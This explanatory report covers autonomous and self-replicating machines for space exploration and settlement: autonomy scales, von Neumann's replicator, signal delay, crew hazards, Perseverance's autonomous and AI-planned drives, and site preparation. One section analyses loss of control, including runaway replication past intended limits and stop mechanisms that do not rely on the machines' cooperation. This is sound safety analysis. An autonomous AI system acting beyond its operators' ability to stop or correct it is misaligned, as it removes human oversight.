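# Intelligent machines in space exploration and settlement: benefits, risks and conditions for safe use

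## What is proposed, and how independent would the machines be?

Intelligent machines in space are probes, rovers, robots and factories that make some decisions themselves. No person has travelled farther than the neighbourhood of the Moon, but uncrewed spacecraft have visited every planet in the Solar System, and most of these spacecraft followed detailed orders from Earth. Under current proposals, machines would build power plants and shelters on the Moon and Mars before settlers arrive, and some would build more machines like themselves. Whether people could stay in charge depends largely on the machines' autonomy, meaning the range of decisions they make without waiting for human instructions.

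### Three proposals

The most modest proposal is to leave exploration to machines. A probe needs no air, food or journey home, and its failure kills nobody. Probes are still subject to planetary protection rules against carrying Earth's microbes to other worlds or bringing foreign organisms back. Such exploration does not obviously require machines that copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote the systems engineer George Friedman, who raised the idea with robotics managers in California. The managers told him it was too difficult for their scientific missions, would take too long to develop and "was not necessary anyway".

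A more ambitious plan sends machines to prepare a site for people. The machines would depend on making fuel, air, water, metals or building material from what they find on site, which engineers call in-situ resource utilisation. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, recommended automating a lunar factory as far as feasible, because human workers would be expensive to keep there and at constant risk.

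Elon Musk, head of the rocket company SpaceX, presented a similar plan for lunar factories to investors in August 2026, as Kovac reported in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. According to Infobae's *El video que hace real el sueño de Elon Musk* (2026), the factories would make satellites for a constellation of up to a million, and electromagnetic launchers on the lunar surface would send them into space. Musk said robots would be useful for the building work but did not say which ones. He had earlier promised to send Optimus, the humanoid robot made by his car company Tesla, to Mars to prepare for a settlement.

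The boldest proposal uses self-replicating machines, which are machines or factories that can build working copies of themselves, including the instructions for further copies. People would send a seed factory, the first set of machines from Earth, and a larger industry would grow from it. Each step of copying in a line of descent is a generation. If every machine builds one copy per generation and keeps working, one machine becomes 1,024 after ten generations, and people have paid to launch only the first. A von Neumann probe is a self-replicating spacecraft that would travel to another star, copy itself there and send the copies onward. The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026) attributes this ambition to SpaceX as well.

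Many designs are possible between an ordinary factory and a machine that copies itself completely. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on why no alien civilisation is visible, calls full replication "a strong and dangerous requirement" and relies instead on partial copying, local repair, scavenged material and a stock of modular spares. Engineers describe such intermediate designs by their closure, the share of materials, parts and operations that a replicating system can supply for itself.

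### From teleoperation to self-chosen goals

Spacecraft engineers already have a scale for autonomy. ECSS (2025), the European body that sets common engineering standards for spacecraft, distinguishes four levels.

At the lowest level, E1, people on the ground control the craft in real time, and the craft does little beyond protecting its own safety. This level includes teleoperation, the direct control of a machine by a person at a distance. The classic example is the Soviet rover Lunokhod 1. From 1970, a crew on Earth drove it across the Moon by watching television pictures.

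At E2, the craft carries out a stored schedule that people wrote beforehand. Voyager 2 flew past Neptune this way in 1989, when a radio message took about four hours to reach it.

E3 adds the ability to react to events. When the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, its landing system compared pictures of the ground with a stored map and steered for a safe spot. The descent took about seven minutes, but signals from Mars took eleven minutes to reach Earth, so the rover had landed before anyone on Earth could know the descent had begun.

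At level E4, people supply a goal and the craft works out the actions, revising its plan when circumstances change. NASA tested this in May 1999 on the Deep Space 1 probe. The probe's software turned goals sent from the ground into a sequence of commands and planned around simulated faults.

One step beyond the European scale would be a machine that chooses its own goals, which no spacecraft has done. The Mars rover Curiosity can select rocks for its laser without human approval, but it uses criteria that scientists gave it. A von Neumann probe is the natural example of a machine that would choose its own goals, though it is hypothetical. If it arrived at an unmapped planet, it might have to decide what was worth studying, what to mine and whether to build at all.

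Higher autonomy does not by itself remove human authority. The ECSS standard requires that ground control be able to switch each autonomous function on or off. In normal operation, a function switched off from the ground must stay off until ground control restores it.

A machine does not need to be highly autonomous to copy itself. The lunar factory in NASA's report was to be remotely controlled and reprogrammable, and Freitas and Merkle describe a development plan in which people would first teleoperate the replicating factory and only later leave it to run alone. People could therefore control every movement of a self-copying machine on the Moon, but the distance makes this impossible farther from Earth.

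### What distance rules out

Signal delay is the time a radio message takes to travel between operator and machine. Radio travels at the speed of light, so better equipment cannot shorten the delay. To see the result of a command, an operator has to wait for the message to reach the machine and the reply to come back.

| Destination | One way | There and back | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | Split-second reactions by an operator on Earth |
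| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes | Live steering; help during a landing or a sudden fault |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | Supervision of any current activity |

Teleoperation works on the Moon, though it is slow and tiring. An operator can move an arm, wait and move it again, but cannot react in time to catch a falling tool. On Mars, almost every task requires machines at E2 or above. These machines must also be able to work without contact with Earth, because the Sun periodically comes between the two planets and blocks the radio link. For deep-space missions, the ECSS standard gives ten days plus the longest such interruption as a typical period of normal operation without ground contact.

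For self-replicating machines, the importance of the communication delay depends on how long a machine takes to make a copy. If a factory on Mars takes a year per copy, and a message and its reply take up to 45 minutes, people could study a worrying report for a month and still send a stop order before the next generation was complete. The difference in delay between the Moon and Mars matters greatly for steering a machine remotely, but hardly at all for ordering it to stop copying itself. At Proxima Centauri, a population that doubled every year would grow about 350-fold between sending its report and receiving the answer.

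### How a machine could copy itself

In a lecture of September 1948, *The general and logical theory of automata*, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could copy itself. His first model is called the kinematic machine because it moves about and handles physical parts. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes it floating on a lake with an unlimited supply of parts: switches, girders, sensors, artificial hands, and tools for cutting and fusing. Von Neumann estimated that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough. The instruction tape is also made of parts, as a zigzag chain of girders on which a protruding girder stands for 1 and a missing one for 0.

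The machine has three working units: a constructor, A, that builds whatever a tape describes; a copier, B, that duplicates any tape; and a controller, C, that starts A and B in the right order. The tape in the machine describes all three units.

1. The controller starts the constructor. Following the tape, the constructor picks up a part, tests whether it is the right one, throws it back if not, and joins the right part to those already in place. At the end a second A + B + C floats beside the first. It has no instructions and can do nothing.
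2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape mark by mark without acting on any of it.
3. The controller inserts the new tape into the new machine.
4. The controller separates the two and activates the offspring or, in von Neumann's words, it will "turn it loose". The offspring can now begin at step 1.

If φ(X) stands for a tape that describes X, the machine (A + B + C) with the tape φ(A + B + C) produces a copy of itself with the same tape. The scheme becomes useful when the tape describes A + B + C + F, where F is any other object that can be built from the available parts. The machine then makes F, such as a solar panel or a section of a shelter, along with its copy.

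Von Neumann answered an old objection to self-copying machines, that such a machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. In his design, the tape holds a finite description of units A, B and C only. The copier duplicates this tape for the offspring, and it needs no description of the tape to do so, just as a photocopier needs no description of the page on its glass. The machine uses one tape in two ways, first as instructions and then as a pattern to copy. Von Neumann also noted that the three units are complete before anyone writes the tape that describes them, so "no vicious circle is involved". Living cells use their DNA in the same two ways, as Freitas and Merkle note. Biologists worked this out after von Neumann had proposed it for machines.

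A related doubt is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, as a car factory makes cars but cars never make factories. Von Neumann agreed that this is true of simple machines, but argued that above a certain level of complexity a machine can build its equal, or something more complicated than itself, because the extra complexity is in the tape.

These answers settle the logic but leave most of the engineering open. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, points out that von Neumann's design made no provision for fuel, energy or repair. The larger gap is where the parts come from. Self-reproduction becomes trivial if the parts are sufficiently sophisticated. NASA's team imagined a robot that "reproduces" by pushing a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Copying a computer file is trivial for much the same reason, because the file relies on an operating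 system that it does not contain, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) observes. The Moon has no supply of ready-made motors and switches, so a factory there would have to make them from local rock using solar energy, or import them.

### The idea since von Neumann

Von Neumann soon moved from the kinematic machine to a model on a grid of squares, which was easier to analyse with mathematical rigour. The grid model was still unfinished when he died in 1957, and according to *From Idea to Reality*, nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

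The idea reached NASA through worries about money. At a workshop in Woods Hole in 1979, a group estimated how long it would take to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. According to Freitas and Merkle, the estimates were 6,000 years if the machines only made solar cells and under 20 years if they also copied themselves. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, took up the argument in a speech that September and said engineers could develop a self-copying machine in "a decade or so".

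The 1980 summer study followed at the University of Santa Clara. Its leaders at first planned to avoid self-replication because they considered it too controversial. Frosch came in the third week and insisted on including it, and four participants formed their own team to work on it. *Advanced automation for space missions*, the study's summary in an astronautics journal, lists the team's self-replicating lunar factory alongside an Earth-observing system, an autonomous explorer and an automated space factory. Frosch left with the change of administration in 1981, and NASA did not fund the plan. Two years later he wrote that he knew of nobody working seriously on the subject.

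Frosch spoke of a decade, but more than four have passed without such a machine. Interest has nonetheless returned, for new reasons. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* cites the engineer Alex Ellery, who argues that 3D printing, robotics and new ways of making electronics are bringing self-sufficient fabrication closer. Some designs now specify mass and power. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) assumes factory modules of 20 tonnes, each drawing two megawatts of electricity. Progress in AI matters mainly for the controller, the part of von Neumann's scheme that has to cope when rock and machinery behave in ways the instructions on the tape do not cover.

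Musk's claims deserve more caution. He has said that Optimus could become the first von Neumann machine, but it would then have to reproduce the industry needed to build it as well as itself. Infobae reports that Tesla ended production of two car models to free factory space for Optimus and is spending heavily on new plants, which gives some idea of how large that industry is.

### What loss of control means

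Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect the machines. It matters only while the machines keep acting. A rover with a dead battery can't respond to commands, but it also does nothing more, so the only loss is the rover. Designers try to keep a faulty machine stable until people can intervene, so that it doesn't break down completely. Under the ECSS standard, a spacecraft with a serious fault enters safe mode, a stable reduced state in which it keeps its radio link open, and it returns to work only when directed by ground controllers.

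In deliberate misuse, the machines obey, but a person gives them harmful orders. For example, a government could order its lunar robots to wreck a rival's power plant while remaining in full control of them. Better parts and testing help prevent breakdowns, and laws and restricted access help prevent misuse. Loss of control requires a way to stop the machines that does not depend on their cooperation.

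One kind of problem can lead to another. A failed radio receiver is an ordinary fault in a probe but a serious one in a factory that keeps building copies of itself. An intruder who changes the command codes is misusing the machine, and the rightful operators lose control of it. Runaway replication, in which copying continues past the number or place the makers intended, may begin as a programming error, which is expensive but correctable if the operators can still halt the copying.

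Autonomy and delay also produce short periods when nobody can intervene, such as Perseverance's seven-minute descent. Engineers accept these because they know in advance how long each will last and what the machine can do during it. At Proxima Centauri, such periods would follow one after another, each lasting at least eight and a half years. The makers of a probe sent there would have to settle the important questions before launch, including whether to build in a replication limit, which caps how many copies or generations the machines can make.

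## Is exploration better left to machines?

Sending robots to Mars is clearly safer than sending people, for two reasons. No one is on board to be hurt, whereas a crew would have to survive years of radiation and isolation. Engineers can also kill most of the microbes on a robot before launch, while a crew would bring trillions of living microbes to a planet that may have life of its own. Scientists disagree about whether robots are also better explorers, because a geologist on the spot can do in minutes what takes a rover a day.

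### The danger to crews

Radiation is the best-measured hazard. Beyond Earth's magnetic field, fast atomic nuclei called galactic cosmic rays pass through spacecraft walls and damage the cells of anyone inside. A detector on the rover Curiosity measured radiation during the flight to Mars and after landing. *Radiation environment in exploration-class space missions and plants’ responses relevant for cultivation*, a review about growing plants in space, lists these readings alongside others from the Moon and the International Space Station, in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that weights radiation by the harm it does to living tissue. People on Earth receive about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources.

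| Place | Measured dose per day | Estimated range over the solar cycle |
|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 0.73 mSv | 0.59 to 0.73 mSv |
| Surface of the Moon | 1.37 mSv | 0.89 to 1.4 mSv |
| On the way to Mars | 1.84 mSv | 1.6 to 2.5 mSv |
| Surface of Mars | 0.64 mSv | 0.57 to 0.88 mSv |

Astronauts receive a lower radiation dose when the Sun is more active, because its magnetic field deflects some of the cosmic rays. Radiation is also weaker on the surface of Mars than on the journey there, because the planet blocks cosmic rays from below and the thin air stops a little of the rest.

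*Radiation dose rate effects* estimates a total dose of roughly 1,000 mSv for a mission of 180 days out, 500 days on the surface and 180 days back, with about two thirds of it coming from the flights. NASA's career limit for an astronaut is 600 mSv. Radiation experts usually estimate that 1,000 mSv raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by about five percentage points. Many volunteers would probably accept that risk, but NASA could not send them under its present limit.

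*3 months transit time to Mars for human missions using SpaceX Starship* (2025) argues for 90-day flights, which would halve the radiation dose in transit. With the same 500-day stay, the total would fall to about 650 mSv. The faster trips would require a dozen tanker flights before each departure and a larger fuel plant on Mars. Crews could wait out solar storms in a small shelter, but cosmic rays are much harder to block. *Evaluation of deep space exploration risks and mitigations against radiation and microgravity* therefore also considers protective drugs, genetic approaches and hibernation, which are a long way from use on a real crew.

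Weightlessness also harms the body. Astronauts lose roughly one percent of the bone in their hips and legs each month unless they exercise hard, and some suffer lasting changes to their eyesight. Gravity on Mars is 38 percent of Earth's, and nobody knows whether that is enough to keep adults healthy for years or to let children develop normally. Landing on Mars is also dangerous, because a lander with people aboard would weigh tens of tonnes, and the heaviest machine to have landed there safely, Perseverance, weighs about one tonne.

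Distance from help makes all these hazards worse. Klaes (2022), in *In Person or Proxy to Mars and Beyond?*, points out that a space-station crew is only hours from safety, whereas travellers to Mars would be months or years from any assistance. The crew would have to deal with a burst appendix or a failed air recycler alone. When a rover breaks down, by contrast, engineers can take weeks to decide what to do.

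### The danger to Martian life

If microbes from Earth reach Mars, scientists may mistake them for Martian life. If the microbes spread, they could also harm any native organisms before anyone has studied them.

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, writes the planetary protection rules that most space agencies follow. It limits how many bacterial spores, the dormant form in which some bacteria survive heat, dryness and radiation, a spacecraft may carry to Mars. To estimate the number, technicians wipe the spacecraft's surfaces, heat the samples to kill most other microbes, and count the colonies that grow.

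- An ordinary Mars lander may carry up to 300,000 spores on its surfaces, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre.
- A lander that looks for living organisms may carry only 30, unless its builders clean and isolate the parts that touch the samples. The limit of 30 also applies to any lander that enters a "special region", a place warm and wet enough for Earth microbes to multiply.
- A lander on the Moon has no spore limit, because nothing could grow there. Its operators mainly have to document what they leave behind.

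The stricter Mars limit goes back to the two Viking landers of 1976, which NASA baked at about 110 °C for more than 20 hours. The landers were still not perfectly sterile, since the test misses bacteria that do not form spores or do not grow in a laboratory. But the limit gives engineers a number they can reach by cleaning, baking and sealing the hardware.

People cannot go through that treatment. A human body contains about 38 trillion bacteria, and a person needs many of them to stay healthy. COSPAR's limits count spores, and few of these bacteria are spores, but a crew would exceed the limits under any plausible conversion. Spacesuits leak, airlocks release a little air each time someone goes out, and a crash would scatter the ship's contents. COSPAR's guidelines for crewed missions acknowledge that people on Mars could not do all their work inside closed systems.

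The damage might stay local, because ultraviolet light on the surface of Mars kills most exposed microbes quickly and mission planners could keep crews away from the special regions. But microbes under a few millimetres of dust would last much longer, and contamination would be harder to contain from a settlement that people drive in and out of for decades than from one expedition.

Astronauts could also bring contamination back to Earth. A robot can seal a rock in a container before sending it home, but a crew that has breathed Martian dust will carry some of it back in their lungs. NASA quarantined the first astronauts to land on the Moon for three weeks, but they had already opened their capsule's hatch in the Pacific, which could have released lunar material. Crawford (2012) argues strongly for human exploration in *Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency*, but he still considers it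 essential for robots to bring back samples from Mars before people can responsibly go.

### What Perseverance decides for itself

Perseverance does most of its own steering. Engineers on Earth choose a destination and mark waypoints, and the rover's navigation software, AutoNav, finds a path from one waypoint to the next. While the rover drives, AutoNav uses paired camera images to build a three-dimensional map of the ground ahead. It marks the rocks and slopes that could damage the rover, compares the possible paths and picks a safe one. At the same time, a second program, visual odometry, measures how far the rover has moved by tracking features on the ground from one picture to the next. Wheel rotations can't give an accurate distance on slippery sand.

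NASA's Perseverance rover had driven 45.22 kilometres on Mars in about five and a half years by 11 October 2026, according to Khaama Press' *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Sets Record With 45.22 Kilometres Driven on Mars*. This beat the record of the older rover Opportunity, which drove 45.16 kilometres in nearly 15 years. Leong (2026), in *NASA Mars Rover Sets Record That Was 15 Years In The Making*, reports that Perseverance drove more than 90 percent of its distance autonomously, compared with roughly 5 percent for Opportunity and its twin, Spirit.

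*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), an account by Perseverance's engineers, gives the same 90 percent figure but also breaks the distance down by driving mode. The rover was free to steer around obstacles for 75 percent of the distance and followed a path sent from Earth for another 23 percent. The 90 percent figure probably includes drives on which the rover analysed the terrain but was not allowed to change its route.

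AutoNav also misses some hazards. It recognises dangerous shapes such as boulders and steep slopes, but NASA notes that it does not detect sand on its own, so engineers mark sandy areas on its map as zones to avoid. In late 2024 the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry had nothing to track. Maimone and colleagues report that this stretch accounts for 42 percent of all such failures up to December 2025. After two drives stopped early, the engineers judged the ground firm, switched off the usual safeguard and set the rover to check its progress only once every 20 metres. On one slope that had looked easy from Earth, the wheels slipped so badly that the team had to find a rockier route and drive parts of it sideways or backwards. Up to 60 engineers have worked on driving the rover and operating its arm and drill.

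The rover is less autonomous in its science. It can pick nearby rocks for its laser, much as Curiosity does, but people choose the rocks it drills. One of its instruments can also automatically examine a spot for longer if the minerals there match a list from scientists.

In December 2025 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that operates the rover, let an AI model choose the waypoints too. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the team used Claude, Anthropic's language model, which can also interpret images. The model received the orbital pictures and slope data that human planners use. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and plotted a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.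 Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

The model drew the routes before the drives began, and the rover still examined the ground along the way. The engineers, the virtual replica and the rover's hazard detection could each have caught a bad route. JPL hopes that such tools will make drives of a kilometre or more routine, with less work for the operators. Two drives show that the method can work, but not how often it would fail or whether its routes are better than an experienced planner's.

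Longer drives also require an accurate estimate of the rover's position, because small errors add up. Maimone and colleagues write that Perseverance corrected its position after a 159-metre drive in February 2026 by matching its own pictures to a stored orbital map. The calculation ran on a commercial processor with faulty memory, so the software repeated it until two runs agreed, which took three attempts.

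### A robot that works through a list

A group from the University of Basel, ETH Zurich and the European Space Agency has tried giving a robot more of the scientific work. They used ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 60 kilograms, with an arm carrying a microscope camera and a Raman spectrometer, which identifies minerals by how they scatter laser light. In a Basel test chamber made to resemble Mars, an operator clicked on three rocks in a panorama. The robot then walked to each rock, placed its instruments and took the measurements without further help.

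*Semi-Autonomous Exploration of Martian and Lunar Analogues with a Legged Robot* (Ligeza, Arm and colleagues, 2026) compares semi-autonomous exploration with the traditional method, in which people review each result before choosing the next step. In *Legged robot could accelerate resource prospecting on the Moon* (2026), lead author Ligeza confirms press reports that the semi-autonomous missions took 12 to 23 minutes and the one guided by people took 41 minutes.

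The comparison was imperfect because there were four fast runs but only one slow one, and the slow run took place in a lunar set-up with different rocks, which may have been harder or easier to identify, as The Brighter Side of News' *Four-legged robots look to speed up Mars and Moon exploration* explains. Universe Today's *Planetary Exploration With Four-Legged Rovers Carrying Only Two Instruments* quotes the paper as saying that the Mars missions collected data 22 percent faster than the lunar one, a much smaller gain than the mission times suggest. The claim that the robot was two or three times as fast is therefore only a rough indication.

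The fast method also produced more mistakes. The guided robot identified all three of its rocks. The semi-autonomous robot identified all three in one run and two in each of the other three runs, or nine out of twelve. According to ScienceBlog's *A Four-Legged Robot Just Showed How to Search for Life on Mars*, in all three failures the arm missed the same carbonate rock because choosing targets from a distant panorama introduced small position errors. A camera that corrected the arm as it moved might solve this. The test chamber had a flat floor, so the runs barely tested the robot's ability to cross rough ground.

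In another incident, sulphur from the Martian session stuck to the foam ring around the microscope and rubbed off on a rock in the lunar session, where the spectrometer detected it. The researchers recognised the error because they had measured the rock beforehand. A robot on Mars would have no earlier measurement to check against, so a molecule from Earth could be mistaken for a trace of life.

The time saved could be much greater on Mars than in Basel. The operators in Basel saw each result almost at once, but a rover's team usually has to wait for the next day's plan, so rovers typically investigate one target per Martian day. A robot that could examine three rocks from a single set of instructions would save about two days.

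### Robots or astronauts?

The astronomers Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees argue for machines in *The End of Astronauts* (2022). Robots cost far less than crews. They also improve every year while the human body stays just as fragile, so Goldsmith and Rees see any advantage astronauts still have as temporary. They would spend public money on robots and leave human spaceflight to private adventurers who accept a high risk of death.

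Crawford had disputed an earlier version of this argument ten years before. He argued that robots look efficient only because people compare the cost of missions and overlook how little a rover gets done. He expected better technology to make rovers larger and more expensive without closing the gap with astronauts. Fourteen years after he wrote, there is enough new evidence to check parts of his comparison.

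The Apollo 17 astronauts drove 35.7 kilometres across the Moon in three days in December 1972. The rover Opportunity took eight years to cover almost the same distance on Mars. Perseverance is much more autonomous, but it has averaged about 23 metres per Martian day, only roughly double Opportunity's pace over those eight years. Its best day, at 412 metres, is also about double Opportunity's best. Apollo 17 averaged nearly 12 kilometres a day, some 500 times Perseverance's average and 29 times its record.

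The engineers' figures help explain why autonomy has made so little difference. Up to December 2025, Perseverance had spent about 467 hours driving in 1,710 Martian days, or 16 minutes a day, and covered around 90 metres per hour of driving. It spends most of its time studying rocks, recharging, keeping warm or waiting for a plan. Better software can reduce the waiting but cannot supply more power or stronger motors. Distance is also a poor measure of science, because a rover that stops to study a rock is still doing its job.

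**Samples.** Apollo brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil from more than 2,000 places on the Moon. When Crawford wrote, robots had returned 0.32 kilograms, all of it collected by Soviet missions from three places. China's Chang'e 5 and Chang'e 6 have since added about 3.7 kilograms, including the first material from the far side. Apollo's total has therefore gone from about 1,200 times the robotic total to a little under 100 times. On Mars, Perseverance's autonomy helped it reach good rocks, and it has collected 29 samples, but they are all still there because it has no rocket to send them to Earth.

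The samples also explain much of Apollo's lead in another of Crawford's comparisons. He divided the number of scientific papers from each programme by the days it spent on the surface, and Apollo's figure was more than 1,000 times that of the Mars rovers. Laboratories are still analysing the rocks from Apollo's 12.5 days on the Moon half a century later, whereas a rover can take no new measurements once it stops working. The next most productive missions on his list were the Soviet ones that returned samples without a crew. His figures therefore support returning samples more strongly than they support sending people to collect them.

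Steve Squyres, who led the science team for Spirit and Opportunity, wrote that most of what the rovers did in a perfect day "a human explorer could do in less than a minute". Taken literally, this makes a person about 1,500 times as fast. In a field test at a crater in the Canadian Arctic, a person in a spacesuit and a rover controlled from California carried out the same exploration tasks. The researchers concluded that people could be 10 to 100 times as productive as rovers.

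This is the most outdated part of the argument. Squyres's ratio is so large because his rovers waited a day for each new set of instructions. The legged robot in Basel needed five or six minutes per rock, including the walk. A flight version would be slower, and identifying a rock that somebody has already picked out is the easy part of geology. But if robots can work through a list of targets between messages, much of the factor of 1,500 disappears. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), which otherwise favours human spaceflight, already accepted that a robot might soon produce as much value per hour as a person at far lower cost.

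**Judgement.** During Apollo 17, Harrison Schmitt, the only trained geologist to walk on the Moon, noticed a patch of orange soil beside a crater, though nobody had told him to look for it. The soil was glass from an ancient volcanic eruption, and in 2008 researchers found traces of water in volcanic glass from the Apollo collection. A rover whose software ranks rocks by a list of criteria could well have missed the soil.

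Robots make lucky finds too. In 2007 the Spirit rover's jammed wheel scraped open a patch of almost pure silica, probably left by hot springs or steam vents. Perseverance drilled a rock called Cheyava Falls that contains a possible sign of ancient microbes, although nobody has confirmed that it comes from life. People on Earth recognised the importance of both finds, which suggests that discovery needs human judgement more often than human presence. A geologist on site can work faster, though, and turn over the next rock at once, while a team on Earth may drive the rover on before realising what it saw. Greater autonomy could make this worse, since a robot that covers more ground between messages also leaves more behind that no person has looked at.

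Apollo cost about $175 billion in 2011 dollars, 70 times as much as Curiosity, but it visited six sites, so each site cost about 12 times as much as Curiosity. Crawford estimates that human missions do 100 to 1,000 times as much exploration as robotic ones for 10 to 100 times the money. The exploration estimate is based partly on how fast robots have worked, and newer robots may be faster.

His other calculation counts only the cost of adding science to a mission that is already funded. The United States went to the Moon for political reasons and would have paid for the rockets anyway. Adding science cost about $2.09 billion, or 1.2 percent of the total, which is less than the price of Curiosity. This reasoning is sound for a scientist whose government has already decided to send astronauts. Goldsmith and Rees have the stronger argument on whether to send them at all, because a government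 making that decision has to count the full cost.

Crawford's warning about rising robot costs has held up well. He quoted $6.5 billion for a mission to bring samples back from Mars. By 2024 NASA's estimate had reached $11 billion, and the agency was looking for a cheaper design.

His case is strongest for the Moon. The journey takes days, there is no native life to protect, and it is the only other world where crews have worked. On Mars, people would still be better than machines at deep drilling, choosing varied samples and following up a surprise, but they would face a much larger dose of radiation and could spoil the search for life. Farther out, machines are almost the only option. Radio signals take more than an hour to reach Saturn's moon Titan, no agency has a crewed ship that could go there, and there is no alternative to machines for exploring other stars.

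### Reasons for going that are not scientific

Governments have rarely sent people into space mainly for science. Crawford himself lists international rivalry, industrial development and jobs as the real motives. Better robots do little to weaken these motives. For example, a rover that could study the Moon's rocks for less money would not help a government that wants its citizens to land there before a rival's.

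Settlement is a separate aim. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* predicts that capable robots will intensify doubts about sending people for science, but makes a strong case for sending them to develop industry in space, since work goes faster with people present. How much of that work robots could do alone is partly an engineering question. But for someone who wants a second home for humanity, the purpose is for people to live on Mars, so robots cannot take their place. Klaes accepts the goal of expansion but doubts that unmodified humans are suited to it, and he expects intelligent machines to crew the first starships.

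Science and settlement conflict on Mars, because scientists want an uncontaminated planet and settlers would begin to contaminate it on the day they landed. If clean robots search the promising sites for life first, a later settlement will do much less harm to science. Otherwise, scientists will have to ask whether each microbe they find near the settlement came with the settlers.

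## How could machines make a site ready before people arrive?

Machines would have to prepare a site in order, because each step depends on earlier ones. They would survey the ground, clear it, install a power supply, make oxygen, water and rocket fuel, and build a shelter against radiation. The base would then run empty for months before people on Earth decided whether a crew could leave. Space agencies have tested small parts of this work in space, but no machine has built a habitat on another world.

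| Step | Done in space | Done only on Earth | Not done yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Maps of ice from orbit; a scoop into Martian ice | Robotic drilling for deep ice | Proof that a particular site has enough usable ice |
| Clearing | Small trenches | Robots digging tonnes of imitation lunar soil | A landing pad or road on another world |
| Power | Solar panels, nuclear batteries, reactors in orbit | A small reactor for use on the ground | A base-sized power plant installed by robots |
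| Oxygen | 122 grams made on Mars | Oxygen from imitation lunar soil | Tonnes of oxygen, made and stored as a liquid |
| Water and fuel | The main chemical reaction, on the space station | Water from frozen imitation soil | Rocket fuel from Martian or lunar ice |
| Shelter | An inflatable room on the space station | A 3D-printed house for a simulated Mars mission | A shelter under soil on another world |
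| Trial run | Space stations left empty for months | A robot arm that opens a hatch by itself | A long run with robots doing all the repairs |

Distance is a bigger problem for resupplying these machines than for steering them. A replacement part can reach the Moon within days of a launch. But the planets line up for an efficient flight to Mars only once every 26 months, so a missing bolt could delay the project by more than two years.

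### Surveying and clearing the ground

Orbiters have photographed Mars in enough detail to show large boulders, and their radar has detected buried ice. In 2008 NASA's Phoenix lander scraped away a few centimetres of soil in the far north and uncovered ice. But maps from orbit show little about how the ground will behave when a machine digs into it. NASA's InSight lander, which arrived in 2018, carried a probe designed to hammer itself up to five metres into the ground. The soil provided too little friction, and after almost two years of attempts the 40-centimetre probe was barely below the surface. Builders would therefore want to dig test holes at the exact site before shipping heavy equipment.

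The Moon's ice is harder to reach because it lies in permanently shadowed craters near the poles. In 2009 NASA crashed a rocket stage into one of these craters and detected water in the debris. A NASA drill landed near the south pole in March 2025 to look for ice, but its lander tipped over, so the drill extended as planned without reaching the ground.

Clearing comes next because landing rockets throw up sand at high speed. When Apollo 12 landed, its exhaust sandblasted Surveyor 3, an old robotic lander about 160 metres away. A base that receives several cargo ships needs a hard landing pad, or a bank of soil between the pad and the equipment. Jaret Matthews, head of the rover company Astrolab, compares the work to developing remote land on Earth, where a builder first needs a road, energy and communications. *‘Pure insanity’* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Astrolab has a $219 million NASA contract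 and plans to launch a rover this year.

Digging is awkward in low gravity because a bulldozer relies on its weight to push soil, and on the Moon it would weigh a sixth as much. NASA's experimental excavator, IPEx, uses two sets of hollow drums that turn in opposite directions, so their sideways forces largely cancel. Its designers want it to move up to ten tonnes of soil during one short lunar mission, but they have tested the method only on Earth.

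### Supplying power

Every machine that has worked on Mars has used solar panels or a nuclear battery, which turns the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity. Perseverance's battery supplies about 110 watts, while a base that makes its own oxygen would need tens of thousands of watts.

Solar panels could supply that much, but dust reduces their output. On Mars, it gradually covered the InSight lander's panels until the lander stopped transmitting in 2022, and a dust storm had ended Opportunity's mission four years earlier. On the Moon, the larger problem is the two-week night. The space entrepreneur Jim Cantrell told Gerut that a lunar factory would need nuclear power for this reason. A few ridges near the lunar poles are sunlit for most of the year, so a base there might run on solar panels and batteries.

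The United States and the Soviet Union have flown more than 30 small reactors in orbit, but nobody has run one on the surface of another world. In 2018 NASA tested a compact reactor in Nevada for 28 hours, including a period at full power. Versions of the design would each produce up to ten kilowatts of electricity. Robots would have to bury such a reactor or place it well away from the living quarters, then lay and connect the power cables. Connecting stiff cables in abrasive dust is harder for a robot than driving.

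### Making oxygen: the example of MOXIE

MOXIE, a device about the size of a microwave oven, made oxygen on Mars aboard the Perseverance rover between 2021 and 2023. Martian air is about 95 percent carbon dioxide. MOXIE filtered and compressed the air, heated it to about 800 °C and passed it over a ceramic cell with a voltage across it. The voltage pulled one oxygen atom from each molecule of carbon dioxide that reacted, leaving carbon monoxide. The oxygen atoms moved through the ceramic and joined in pairs on the other side, away from the waste gas.

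JPL's *NASA’s Oxygen-Generating Experiment MOXIE Completes Mars Mission* (2023) reports a peak output of 12 grams of oxygen an hour, twice NASA's original goal, at a purity of at least 98 percent. MOXIE ran 16 times over a full Martian year and made 122 grams in total, about what a small dog breathes in ten hours.

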